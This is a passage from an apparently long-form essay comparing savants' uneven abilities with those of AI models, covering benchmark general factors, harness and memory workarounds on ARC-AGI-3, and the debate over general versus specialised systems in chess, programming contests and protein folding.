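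Smith, Tsimpli and a colleague also taught Christopher an invented language in which some of the rules were unlike those of any human language. He learned the natural parts easily but had trouble with the unnatural ones. Ordinary students eventually learned an unnatural way of making a sentence negative, presumably by treating it as a puzzle. General reasoning helped them where a talent for languages did not, much as DeKeyser thinks analysis helps adult immigrants. But neither they nor Christopher discovered a rule that required counting to the third word of a sentence. The students might have found it if someone had presented it as a number puzzle.

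The psychologist Mike Anderson has a theory of how such uneven minds are possible. He distinguishes thinking, whose speed varies between people and accounts for most differences in IQ, from modules, specialised systems that work without thinking. Seeing in depth is one example, and in his view theory of mind may be another. A person whose thinking is slow can still have modules that work well. Anderson (1999), in *Mental Retardation General Intelligence and Modularity*, uses this to explain savants and people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition in which language is often much better than reasoning about shapes.

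Anderson also argues that a low IQ can have two causes. A person's thinking may be slow in general, or one damaged module may affect everything else. A child who doesn't understand other people's intentions, for example, learns less from parents and teachers, and may later do badly on an IQ test even if his thinking is fast. Some savants may therefore have more general ability than their scores suggest, and could be using it in the one field their deficit leaves open. To test this, researchers could measure how quickly savants make very simple judgements that require little knowledge or language. If their thinking is slow in general, they should be slow at these judgements too.

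## How AI systems get around their weak spots

AI systems can be as uneven as savants. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored OpenAI's GPT-5 on ten broad abilities, using tasks adapted from human intelligence tests. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 40 per cent for processing images, and zero for storing new memories. (These are the scores that Fourati averaged more strictly.) Later models are much stronger, but they can also lose track of what they worked out a few minutes earlier. Engineers get round such weaknesses by letting a model write out its reasoning at length, run programs or keep notes.

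These workarounds look like general intelligence making up for a missing ability, so it helps to ask first what in AI models resembles g.

### Whether AI models have a general factor

Researchers look for a general factor in AI models much as psychologists look for g in people. They treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard set of problems for AI systems) as a test. They put all the benchmarks on the same scale and calculate how strongly each pair correlates across models. Then they find the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, called the first principal component. If every benchmark has a similar positive weight, this sum is close to a simple average and serves as a general factor.

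The share of variation that the first component accounts for depends on how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If every pair of K benchmarks correlates at r, that share is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. With five benchmarks, it is 20 per cent if r is 0, 60 per cent if r is 0.5 and 92 per cent if r is 0.9.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed 19 language models on five benchmarks of general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation, compared with 40 to 60 per cent in typical human test batteries. Much of this is because newer models are better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the average correlation was 0.71 and the first component's share fell to 77 per cent, as expected from that correlation. He also cites a 2024 study of 591 models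 by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who found a general factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation. They thought it resembled crystallised intelligence and found little sign of fluid intelligence.

Krakauer argues that the factor has weakened as developers have begun to specialise. On four of the benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent among four models from late 2024 onwards. He accepts that four models are too few to confirm this. If four models had random scores on four benchmarks, the first component would typically account for about 60 per cent.

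Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative. Some of this is due to arithmetic, not to a tendency for models that are unusually good at one thing to be unusually bad at another. The factor is nearly an average, so what is left of a model's five scores has to add up to about zero, and any positive remainders must be offset by negative ones. This alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25, close to the −0.24 he found. The pattern among the benchmarks is more informative. Competition mathematics correlated positively with advanced science (0.59), as did school mathematics with programming (0.53), while school mathematics and advanced science had a strong negative correlation (−0.80).

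The research organisation Epoch AI did a similar analysis in 2025 on the data behind its capabilities index, which combines 39 benchmarks. According to *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounted for about half of the variation, and its weights were all positive. The second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

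The large first component has two possible explanations. There may be a single underlying ability, so that improving it makes a model better at everything. Or there may be many separate abilities, which developers work on all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result.

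Benchmark scores correlate strongly, even across subjects. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median correlation of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. It warns that these figures are higher when the models come from a wide range of years. Studies disagree on how many factors underlie these scores. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another that found one.

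### Why a general factor is not evidence of compensation

None of these analyses shows that a strength can make up for a weakness within one model. Newer cars tend to have both better engines and better brakes than older ones, so engine and brake quality would correlate across cars. But a powerful engine doesn't help a car with bad brakes stop. Similarly, models that reason well may also have good vision simply because their developers worked on both.

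This kind of analysis can also miss a weakness that all models share. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new memories. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary and can't correlate with anything, so the test doesn't affect the results, however much the missing ability matters in practice.

Adding people to the data makes a single scale much less useful. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, points out that most people solve nearly all the puzzles in some tests of abstract reasoning but do little better than chance on advanced science questions, while many AI models do the reverse. The lab therefore estimated four abilities instead of one. In late August 2026, before the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, it found that the best models beat every human group, including committees of experts, on scientific knowledge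 and reasoning. They were probably ahead of the average person but behind human experts on fluid intelligence. These estimates are uncertain because the lab's table of scores was only 6 per cent full, and four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently.

The lab's statistical model is compensatory: it adds a system's four abilities together, so strength in one can offset weakness in another. The lab also tried a non-compensatory model, but the calculation did not settle on an answer. This failure is weak evidence about which kind is right, because the average system had only about six scores, and these were totals for whole benchmarks, not results on individual problems.

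### Measuring generality without a single scale

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues proposed a way to measure how general a system is without comparing it to others. They plot the share of tasks it solves at each level of difficulty and treat the area under this curve as its capability. A system is highly general if the curve drops sharply, meaning that it solves nearly everything up to some difficulty and nearly nothing beyond that.

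Suppose task difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One system solves every task up to 5 and none above it, while another solves half the tasks at every level, perhaps because it is very good at chess and very bad at arithmetic. Both have a capability of 5. To compare their generality, let C be a system's capability and D the average difficulty of the tasks it solves, and define its spread as the square root of C(2D − C). The first system has a D of 2.5 and a spread of 0, while the second has a D of 5 and a spread of 5. Generality is 1 divided by the spread, so the second system scores 0.2 and the first is as general as possible.

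This measure covers only a system's results, not how it got them. If the uneven system began using a calculator, its generality would rise even though its own arithmetic had not improved. Measured generality also depends on whether difficulty is defined by what people find hard or by what AI systems find hard. AI systems fail many tasks that are easy for people and pass many that are hard for them, so the same systems would look much more general on a scale based on what AI systems find hard.

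The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that no single scale of intelligence is right. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment. To turn this into one number, somebody would have to list all the goals and environments and decide how much each should count. In their view, any such choice is arbitrary, and a different, equally reasonable choice could rank the same systems differently. For instance, human vision takes a lot of complex processing, but it isn't clear whether it belongs on the same scale as solving verbal puzzles.

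The intelligence of AI systems has been called "strange" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. Neither an obvious mistake nor an excellent IQ score is therefore enough to prove whether a system has general intelligence. People who do well on IQ tests may also have other useful abilities, but the same can't be assumed of a machine.

The benchmark studies support part of this argument. A single number summarises the differences between AI models fairly well, partly because developers build them in similar ways and compete on the same tests, but it works badly when the scale also includes people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are therefore more convincing about comparisons between people and machines than about those between last year's models and this year's. If they are right, though, asking whether an AI system's general intelligence makes up for its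 weaknesses is too vague, because the question has to specify which strength makes up for which weakness, and on what task.

### Longer written reasoning

A language model produces text one small piece at a time and does roughly the same amount of computation for each piece, which limits how much it can work out at once. It can use its skill at writing to make up for this limit by writing out the steps of a problem. To give the product of 47 and 36 immediately, it must get to 1,692 almost in one step. If it first writes that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, each step is easier, and it can then add the two results it has written.

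Longer reasoning helps only if the problem divides into steps that the model can do. An error in an early step can also spoil the steps after it. Huang and colleagues found that longer reasoning on planning problems can improve one part of a task and leave another almost unchanged.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games, gives a recent measure of the benefit. Players must work out the rules and the goal by trying things and watching what happens. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's September 2026 results at six levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's earlier reasoning and condenses the record when it gets long.

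| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

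In the Standard harness, going from no extra reasoning to the maximum raised the score by 27.5 points and cut the cost by almost half. A player who plans well wastes fewer moves, and each move costs money, so a workaround that takes more effort at each step can still be cheaper overall.

But the benefit wasn't steady. A little reasoning gave a worse score than none, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. Going from medium to high effort added 16 points, while the next two steps added only about 4 and 3. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that gains from longer reasoning typically level off like this.

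### Code in place of arithmetic and perception

A model that makes mistakes in long calculations can write and run a short program instead, so it only has to choose the right calculation. Code can also help with weak perception. In ARC-AGI-3, the model receives each picture as a grid of characters. It could easily overlook one square that changed colour, but a program can compare the new grid to the old one and list every difference. Another program can search for the shortest path through a maze, so the model doesn't have to judge from the characters which passages are open.

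The program needs exact input. If the model has to copy a maze from a blurred photograph, it may put a wall in the wrong place, and the program will then correctly solve a maze that differs from the one in the photograph.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a more elaborate harness called PRO-LONG, in which it could write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra first wrote a program for finding its way, then one for combat and one that modelled how the patrols moved. A fourth program compared predictions with what happened in the game. This one may have been especially useful because it could reveal mistakes in the others.

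ARC Prize gives no score or cost for these runs, so they show how a model can use code but not how much the code helps. A proper test would run the same model on the same games with and without the ability to run programs, and include the cost of writing the programs. ARC Prize also warns against comparing these runs directly with human results, because the people it tested had no such tools.

Even without a score, the maze programs are an interesting case of compensation. Astra was not given a maze-solver but used its general programming skill to write one. Bostrom's idea of indirect reach would predict the same thing on a much larger scale. J.C. also designed his own memory system, but he had to operate it himself every day, whereas a program can do its part of the work alone.

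### Notes in place of lasting memory

Using a language model doesn't normally change what it learned in training. The model can work only with what it learned then and the text in its context window, which is the amount it can take in at once. When a long task fills the window, the surrounding software has to drop or shorten some of the text. Dropped text is lost unless the model, the software or a person has stored it elsewhere.

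OpenAI tested how much this matters after its GPT-5.6 Sol model did badly on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the official harness. After each action, it discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes about them, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest parts.

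Suppose the model works out on its tenth move that pressing a blue square rotates a bridge, and plans to rotate it twice and then cross. On the eleventh move, it can see that it pressed the blue square, but it no longer has the plan. It has to work out the purpose of the bridge again before it can act sensibly, and it may come to a different conclusion.

OpenAI kept the private reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises a long record so that the model can continue from the summary. This gave Sol a better record of its own work, and its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent while it produced only about a sixth as much text. Even with both settings on, Sol scored below OpenAI's estimate of 48 per cent for the average human tester, so memory wasn't its only weakness.

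OpenAI had an interest in this result, because it was testing its own model and explaining away a poor score. It also didn't report separate scores for the two settings. The official harness already allowed brief notes, so the test compares brief notes with a much fuller record, rather than a model that has notes with one that has none.

### Astra's two scores

GPT-6 Astra's headline scores are 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness at maximum effort and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter at high effort. The gap is also large when the effort levels match, with scores of 62.7 and 98.6 per cent at maximum effort and 54.8 and 99.9 per cent at high effort. Since the model is the same in both harnesses, most of its failures in the Standard harness can't be due to an inability to understand the games.

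The Provider Adapter mainly removes the need for compensation, because it preserves the reasoning that the Standard harness discards. OpenAI's engineers designed these features, so the improvement to 99.9 per cent doesn't show that Astra found its own way around a weakness.

Astra's score of 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness is better evidence that general ability can compensate. Astra had to decide what to write down and then rebuild its plans from its notes, and it developed a shorthand for this. One note recorded which points on the screen to press to rotate an object or lengthen part of it. Another listed several such changes in the order Astra intended to make them. With these notes and a great deal of reasoning, Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8 per cent in the same harness. But Astra's training may also have given it an advantage unrelated to making up for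 lost memory.

The effect of reasoning effort also fits this account. Without its earlier reasoning, Astra gained 27.5 points from maximum effort, as one would expect if it had to keep reconstructing what it had lost. It gained about two points when it had its earlier reasoning, but it already scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter with no extra effort, so it could not have gained much more there.

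ARC Prize also reports a nearly direct measurement of how much extra text and time substitution takes. Across public and private games, Astra solved 167 combinations of game and effort level in both harnesses. On these, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and was about 3.66 times as fast in the Provider Adapter, compared with managing with its own notes. The full difference is probably larger, because these figures leave out the games that Astra solved only in the Provider Adapter.

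The two scores don't show how much the notes contributed, because even the Standard harness lets Astra write them. Without notes, Astra might have scored 5 per cent, in which case they recovered most of what it had lost, or 55, in which case they recovered little. A version of the harness that allowed no notes would answer this. Another that kept the reasoning but left out compaction would show which of those two features matters more.

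The scores are also weak evidence about lasting memory, because Astra only had to remember what happened earlier in the same game. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, which makes it easier to decide what to write down. ARC Prize says that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world and that it isn't claiming Astra is an AGI.

Some news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, which made the new model look like a bigger advance than it was. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article by the technology news site TNW, explains that the two scores came from different harnesses and says that TNW had made the same comparison. It also reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no extra reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness, so keeping the memory helped far more on this task than extra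 reasoning without it.

### Whether workarounds count

Hendrycks and colleagues call the use of strengths to cover profound weaknesses a "capability contortion" and say that it creates "a brittle illusion of general capability". Their main example is a model that relies on a very large context window because it can't store lasting memories. A programmer might have to give the model an entire codebase each time, whereas a human colleague would remember it. They object that this is inefficient and expensive, can overload the model's attention, and won't work for tasks that depend on days or weeks of experience. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, likewise says that models use large context windows or outside storage to "fake persistence".

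Hendrycks and colleagues also give the example of search tools, which let a model that can't reliably recall a fact look it up in a database and answer correctly. They argue that this hides two weaknesses, since the model still can't recall the fact by itself and still has no growing memory of its own experience. For instance, it might find the right dose of a drug but not know that the patient mentioned an allergy last month. They would prefer a memory module that keeps adjusting the model as it learns from experience, which would fix the underlying weakness.

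"A Definition of AGI" compares a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. This is a non-compensatory model, in which strength in one ability cannot make up for the lack of another. According to the paper, a system that scored 90 per cent overall but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia. The paper also argues that people who mistake workarounds for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

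*A bad definition of AGI*, a reply on the LessWrong forum, asks why written reasoning isn't a contortion too. Written reasoning also uses a strength, writing, to cover a weakness in logic. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues allowed it when they tested GPT-5, while ruling out external tools when they tested the model's memory. According to the reply, expense can't justify treating the two differently, because training a language model is also an enormously expensive way to get results.

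The reply is that we should judge a mind by what it thinks, whatever it uses to think with. Its example comes from the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which a species called the tines live in packs. One tine is about as clever as a wolf, but four or five of them, exchanging thoughts by sound, form a single person as intelligent as a human. Testing each animal separately would miss that person. Similarly, if a model and its tools together form one mind, testing the model without its tools may miss that mind.

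Others have reached a similar position for practical reasons. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind deliberately based their levels of AGI on what a system can do, not how it does it. OpenAI wants people to compare models using the settings its products use. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result but thinks a future AGI should also be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness.

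The objection about written reasoning is a good one, because people who do long sums on paper still count as knowing arithmetic. It is hard to justify letting a model write out its reasoning but not keep notes for later. The ARC-AGI-3 evidence also doesn't support the claim that memory workarounds are inefficient, at least within a single game, where the Provider Adapter was both faster and cheaper.

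But how Astra gets around a weakness can still matter. The score is enough for someone who wants to know whether it can finish a particular game, but for someone who plans to rely on it for months, it matters whether it remembers what happened or only has a record, because the two fail in different situations. A record has the same gaps as J.C.'s journal. Researchers could test which one an AI system has by having it work with the same team for several weeks, then giving it a task that depends on a remark from the first week that seemed too trivial to record.

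## General systems against specialised ones in performance and cost

A general system that works around a weakness may still do the task worse, or use more resources, than a system built for it. Evolutionary psychologists argued about how this applies to the human mind long before engineers could test it on AI. Some of them think natural selection would nearly always favour a set of specialised abilities over a single general one, because each specialised ability does its own job better.

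### The evolutionary case for specialised minds

Cosmides and Tooby (1994) argue in *Origins of domain specificity* that when two problems need different solutions, two specialised mechanisms will do better than a general one that has to compromise between them. They use the example of vervet monkeys, which have a different alarm call for each of their main predators. A monkey climbs a tree when it hears the leopard call, looks up or dives into a bush at the eagle call, and stands up and searches the grass at the snake call. With only one general alarm, it wouldn't know which to do.

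They also make the stronger claim that a mind with only general mechanisms could not have survived. It would have trouble recognising its mistakes. Avoiding relatives is sensible when choosing a sexual partner but harmful when a relative needs help, so a general learner has no single standard of success to apply to both. Some useful facts also can't be learned in one lifetime. For instance, inbreeding makes illness more likely in children, but one person's family is too small a sample to show this.

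The difficulty most relevant to AI is the number of possibilities, which Cosmides and Tooby call combinatorial explosion. If a plan has ten steps with ten options at each, there are ten billion possible plans, and checking a thousand a second would take almost four months. A specialised mechanism that rules out all but two options at each step leaves 1,024 plans, which would take about a second to check.

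The other two difficulties apply less to AI, because engineers define what counts as an error, and a language model learns from text that many generations wrote. Combinatorial explosion affects any system that searches for a plan, but a general learner can learn from experience which options to ignore, as chess players do when they learn to recognise positions. The argument shows that a capable mind needs such shortcuts, but not that it has to start with them.

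In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence* (2002), Cosmides and Tooby say people have improvisational intelligence, the ability to solve new problems. They contrast it with dedicated intelligence, which solves a fixed set of problems. A desert ant, for example, uses dedicated intelligence to walk straight home across ground with few landmarks after a long, winding search for food. Cosmides and Tooby suggest that improvisational intelligence may come from bundling many dedicated abilities together, with further machinery to control how information passes between them. If so, losing one dedicated ability could weaken a mind's general ability too.

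### The case for general mechanisms

Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, agree that a mind with only general mechanisms could not have evolved. They think motives solve much of the problem of having too many possible actions to consider. Hunger gives a child a goal, and she knows she has reached it when she eats, so she doesn't have to consider everything she could possibly do. She can cry for her mother, copy her brother, repeat what worked yesterday or make a plan. Once evolution had supplied hunger, it didn't have to supply a separate mechanism for each way of getting food.

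This explains well how a general learner recognises success, but it deals less well with combinatorial explosion, because the child can know the goal without knowing which of the many possible plans will reach it. Memory and imitation help her choose a plan, but only if somebody has already found one that works.

Chiappe and MacDonald also dispute the idea that our ancestors faced the same problems generation after generation. Pollen records from Europe show repeated changes between forest and cold, dry grassland over the past million years, and some swings between glacial and warm conditions took only decades. A specialised mechanism evolves slowly, so it would often have been out of date, and general learning and reasoning would have been more useful.

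Ravens may have some of this ability too. The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string, a problem ravens don't meet in the wild. Some soon worked out how to pull up a length of string with the beak, hold it with a foot and pull again. Grasping with the beak and the foot may be innate, but the sequence was new. The ravens used a general ability to combine specialised ones, which is closer to Cosmides and Tooby's bundle than the dispute suggests.

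### Whether intelligence helps only with new problems

In *General Intelligence as a Domain-Specific Adaptation* (2004), the psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa argues that general intelligence evolved as one specialised mental mechanism among many, for solving rare, new problems such as a bush fire or a flash flood. He thinks it matters so much today only because nearly everything around us is new in evolutionary terms. He therefore predicts that intelligent people will be better at new kinds of problem, but no better at ancient ones such as finding a mate, dealing with friends or spotting a cheat.

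Some of Kanazawa's evidence comes from a large American survey that included a ten-word vocabulary test. Vocabulary correlated at 0.53 with years of schooling and 0.19 with income, but at almost exactly zero with ever having married. People with better vocabularies also had slightly fewer children (−0.12). But these figures reflect what people want as well as what they can do. Choosing to have fewer children doesn't show a lack of ability, and Kanazawa accepts that very bright people may not want to marry or have children.

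His better evidence comes from the Wason selection task. In the usual version, people see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to say which cards could disprove a rule such as "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". The answer is the A and any card showing a number other than 3. According to Scientific American's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?*, only 10 to 20 per cent of people get this right, but over 75 per cent succeed when the same logic is set in a familiar social situation. Cosmides and Tooby attribute the difference to a specialised ability to detect cheats.

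Kanazawa cites a study by Keith Stanovich and Richard West in which students who solved the abstract version scored much higher on the SAT, an American university entrance test, than those who did not (d = 0.82). For two versions about social rules, the differences were only 0.35 and 0.09. This is roughly what Kanazawa predicted, but other studies had found the opposite or no difference.

In *General intelligence predicts reasoning ability even for evolutionarily familiar content*, Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2011) ran a more careful test with 112 pupils at a selective English sixth-form college. The pupils attempted 70 problems of three kinds, all set in everyday situations. In one problem, a man tells his friends that anyone who orders beer at dinner has to buy him a drink at the bar. To catch a cheat, he should check those who ordered beer and those who didn't buy him a drink. The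 researchers also estimated each pupil's general intelligence from tests of reasoning, memory and speed.

| Kind of rule | Example | Correlation of intelligence with accuracy | Correlation with response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | Diet soda must be in a purple container | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Precaution | Surfers in cold water must wear a wetsuit | 0.36 | −0.12 |
| Social exchange | Anyone who borrows the motorcycle must wash it | 0.44 | −0.07 |

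Kanazawa's theory predicts correlations near zero in the lower two rows, but these were higher than the one for arbitrary rules, partly because the test measured accuracy with those rules less reliably. Correcting for this gives about 0.36, 0.44 and 0.51, which still contradicts his theory. The pupils were more accurate and faster with precautions and social exchange than with arbitrary rules, so a specialised ability may well have helped all of them, while general intelligence gave the brighter ones a further advantage. None of the correlations with response time was significant. Perhaps the specialised mechanisms provide the speed, as Scientific American suggests, but the pupils had only four seconds for each card, which limited how much their response times could differ.

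The main criticism of Kanazawa is that g describes differences between people, so it can't be a mechanism inside one person. Borsboom and Dolan, in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation* (2006), compare it to birth weight. Differences in birth weight may help explain differences in health and athletic ability, but birth weight isn't an organ that keeps a person healthy. So even a correct theory of how humans came to solve new problems would not be a theory of g. Penke, Borsboom and colleagues later rejected both of Kanazawa's main claims, that g is an adaptation and that it is an adaptation to novelty. Koenigshofer (2017) agreed that general intelligence is an adaptation, but proposed that it evolved to deal with abstract relations that kept recurring in our ancestors' world.

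Even if Kanazawa were right, intelligence might still help people with a deficit, because his prediction concerns people whose specialised mechanisms work. For someone who has never had an intuitive sense of what others are thinking, every conversation may be a new kind of problem. Kanazawa uses autistic people with normal IQs as evidence that intelligence and theory of mind are independent, but their independence doesn't show that one can't partly replace the other.

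### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Another argument against general systems comes from the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s. Roughly, these show that no method of learning or searching does better than any other on average across all possible problems.

Suppose, for example, that someone has noted whether it rained on each of the last three days and wants to predict the fourth. There are 16 possible four-day records. Any three days of weather fit exactly two of them, one with rain on the fourth day and one without, so any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. Over all 16 records, predicting the same weather as the day before is therefore right exactly half the time, and so is predicting the opposite.

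But the 16 records are equally common only if the weather is completely random. If each day has an 80 per cent chance of being like the day before, the first rule is right 80 per cent of the time and the second only 20 per cent. The theorem is still true, but it covers a huge number of imaginary worlds in which the past can't be used to predict the future, and we don't need a system that does well in those.

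*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem to argue that a truly general AI isn't feasible. It adds that a system with limited energy will have almost none left for each task if it spreads that energy over an infinite number of them. The argument rules out a system that is the best at everything imaginable, but few people are trying to build one. The theorem doesn't show that specialists are better either, because over all possible problems a specialist does no better than any other system. A specialist does well only because its design fits the problems it gets, and a general system trained on a wide range of real problems can fit them too.

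Learning one task often helps with another, contrary to what the energy argument assumes. A system that learns algebra, for example, needs less training to learn physics. But Goldfeder and colleagues point out that tasks can also compete for space in a network, so that training on one makes the system worse at another. They call this negative transfer. Whether one system can match a set of specialists therefore depends on how much the tasks have in common and how much room the system has, and we can't work out the answer from theory alone.

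### Chess

In chess, dedicated programs have been far ahead of general models. Stockfish, a free chess engine, has a rating of about 3,600 on the lists that rank computer programs. The highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, though the human and computer lists aren't strictly comparable. In August 2025, the data-science site Kaggle held a tournament for general language models, which had to choose their moves without a chess engine. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final by four games to none. Carlsen, who was commentating, estimated o3's rating at about 1,200, the level of a casual player. If that rating and Stockfish's were comparable, the 2,400-point gap would mean that o3 would score about one point in a million games against Stockfish.

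General models have improved a lot since then, so the gap may now be smaller. The difference in computation is also very large. Suppose a language model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, with two arithmetic operations per parameter, and writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before it moves. That comes to about 10^15 operations. An engine that examines a million positions in a second, at about 100,000 operations each, uses about 10^11. On these rough assumptions, the language model does 10,000 times as much computation as the engine and still chooses a worse move.

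The transformer, the type of network behind language models, isn't the main reason they play chess poorly. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a transformer on Stockfish's assessments of positions from ten million games. It had only 270 million parameters, very few by today's standards, and didn't search ahead, yet it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. General models could probably play much better if their developers trained them on this much chess, but few users would notice the improvement.

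### Programming contests

OpenAI compared a general model with a specialised one in a February 2025 paper, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. The company trained its general reasoning model o1 further on programming to make o1-ioi, which it entered in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school pupils. Engineers also designed a strategy for o1-ioi, which was to divide each problem into parts, write 10,000 programs for each part, group those that gave the same outputs, and use further tests to choose which to submit. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, without this strategy.

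| System | Rating on Codeforces, a contest website | 2024 Olympiad score, with 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (general) | 1,673 | Not reported |
| o1-ioi (specialised) | 2,214 | 213 |
| o3 (general, newer) | 2,724 | 396 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. The specialised system reached 362 only when OpenAI let it submit 10,000 programs per problem, while o3 passed the gold threshold under the normal submission limit. OpenAI chose o3's submissions from about 1,000 programs per problem, so o3 also needed fewer attempts, though the paper doesn't give the cost of each attempt. Without being told to, o3 sometimes wrote a slow but simple program to check the answers of a faster one.

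OpenAI concluded that making general models stronger is a better path than designing strategies for each contest by hand. But o3 was newer and had much more training than o1-ioi, the specialised model. Comparing o1-ioi with o1 is fairer because they share the same starting point. Specialisation raised o1's rating by 541 points, slightly more than o3's 510-point lead over o1-ioi. Even so, o3, the next general model, overtook o1-ioi within months. A company that specialises a model has to do it again for each new generation or fall behind.

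General models continued to improve in programming contests. In August 2025, OpenAI reported a gold-medal score at that year's Olympiad, using several general reasoning models that it hadn't trained for the event. The following month, its general models solved all 12 problems from the world finals for university teams, where the best human team solved 11. Unlike chess, programming gives developers a strong commercial reason to train general models on it, and a general model trained this heavily on programming is partly a specialist.

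### Protein structure

Goldfeder and colleagues give AlphaFold as their main example of what specialisation can do. This Google DeepMind system predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks, and it was far more accurate than earlier methods. They expect that an AI asked to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry would be worse at the predictions than AlphaFold, unless it developed specialised parts of its own. That is plausible, but they don't cite a test in which a general model predicted protein shapes without AlphaFold or a similar program. Such a test would also have little practical value, because a general model that needed a protein's shape could run AlphaFold.

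### Building or calling a specialist

A general system can often leave the hard part of a task to a specialised program. It then has to recognise the kind of task, find or write a suitable program, give it the right input and judge whether the output makes sense. Using a chess program, for example, is a better way to play chess than reasoning about each move in words. Goldfeder and colleagues note that writing a program that beats Carlsen is no longer very hard, so an AI system that programs well could play very strong chess even if it judged positions poorly itself.

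Whether a general system should reason through a task or use a specialist depends partly on how often the task is repeated. Let g be the cost of doing the task once by general reasoning, s the cost with a specialist, and B the cost of building the specialist. For n repetitions, general reasoning costs ng and the specialist costs B + ns, so if g > s, the specialist is cheaper once n exceeds B/(g − s). If reasoning about a chess move costs 10 cents, an engine's move costs almost nothing and writing the engine costs $20, the engine pays for itself after 200 moves, or about five games. If an engine already exists, B is close to zero and using it saves money from the first move.

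For a task that comes up only once, the general method may be cheaper even if it is thousands of times less efficient per step. A fair comparison between a generalist and a specialist therefore has to account for how often the task recurs and who pays to build the specialist. It should also include the effects of mistakes in choosing and using the tool. A general model that cannot recognise a reasonable protein might send AlphaFold the wrong sequence and accept the result.

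AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in 2017, is an early example of a general method that produces specialised systems. One learning procedure, given only the rules, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. But it trained a separate network for each game, so the chess network couldn't play Go. AlphaZero beat the Stockfish chess program of the time while examining about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Its network did far more computation on each position and ran on specialised chips, so AlphaZero didn't necessarily use less computation overall.

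Specialisation can also happen inside a single model. Many large language models now contain groups of parameters called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Goldfeder and colleagues see this as an admission that breadth depends on specialised parts. The evidence is less clear, because when the French company Mistral examined its Mixtral model in 2024, it found no obvious tendency for particular experts to handle particular topics. Using only a few experts at a time saves computation whether or not any of them specialises in the ordinary sense.

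### One general mind or many services

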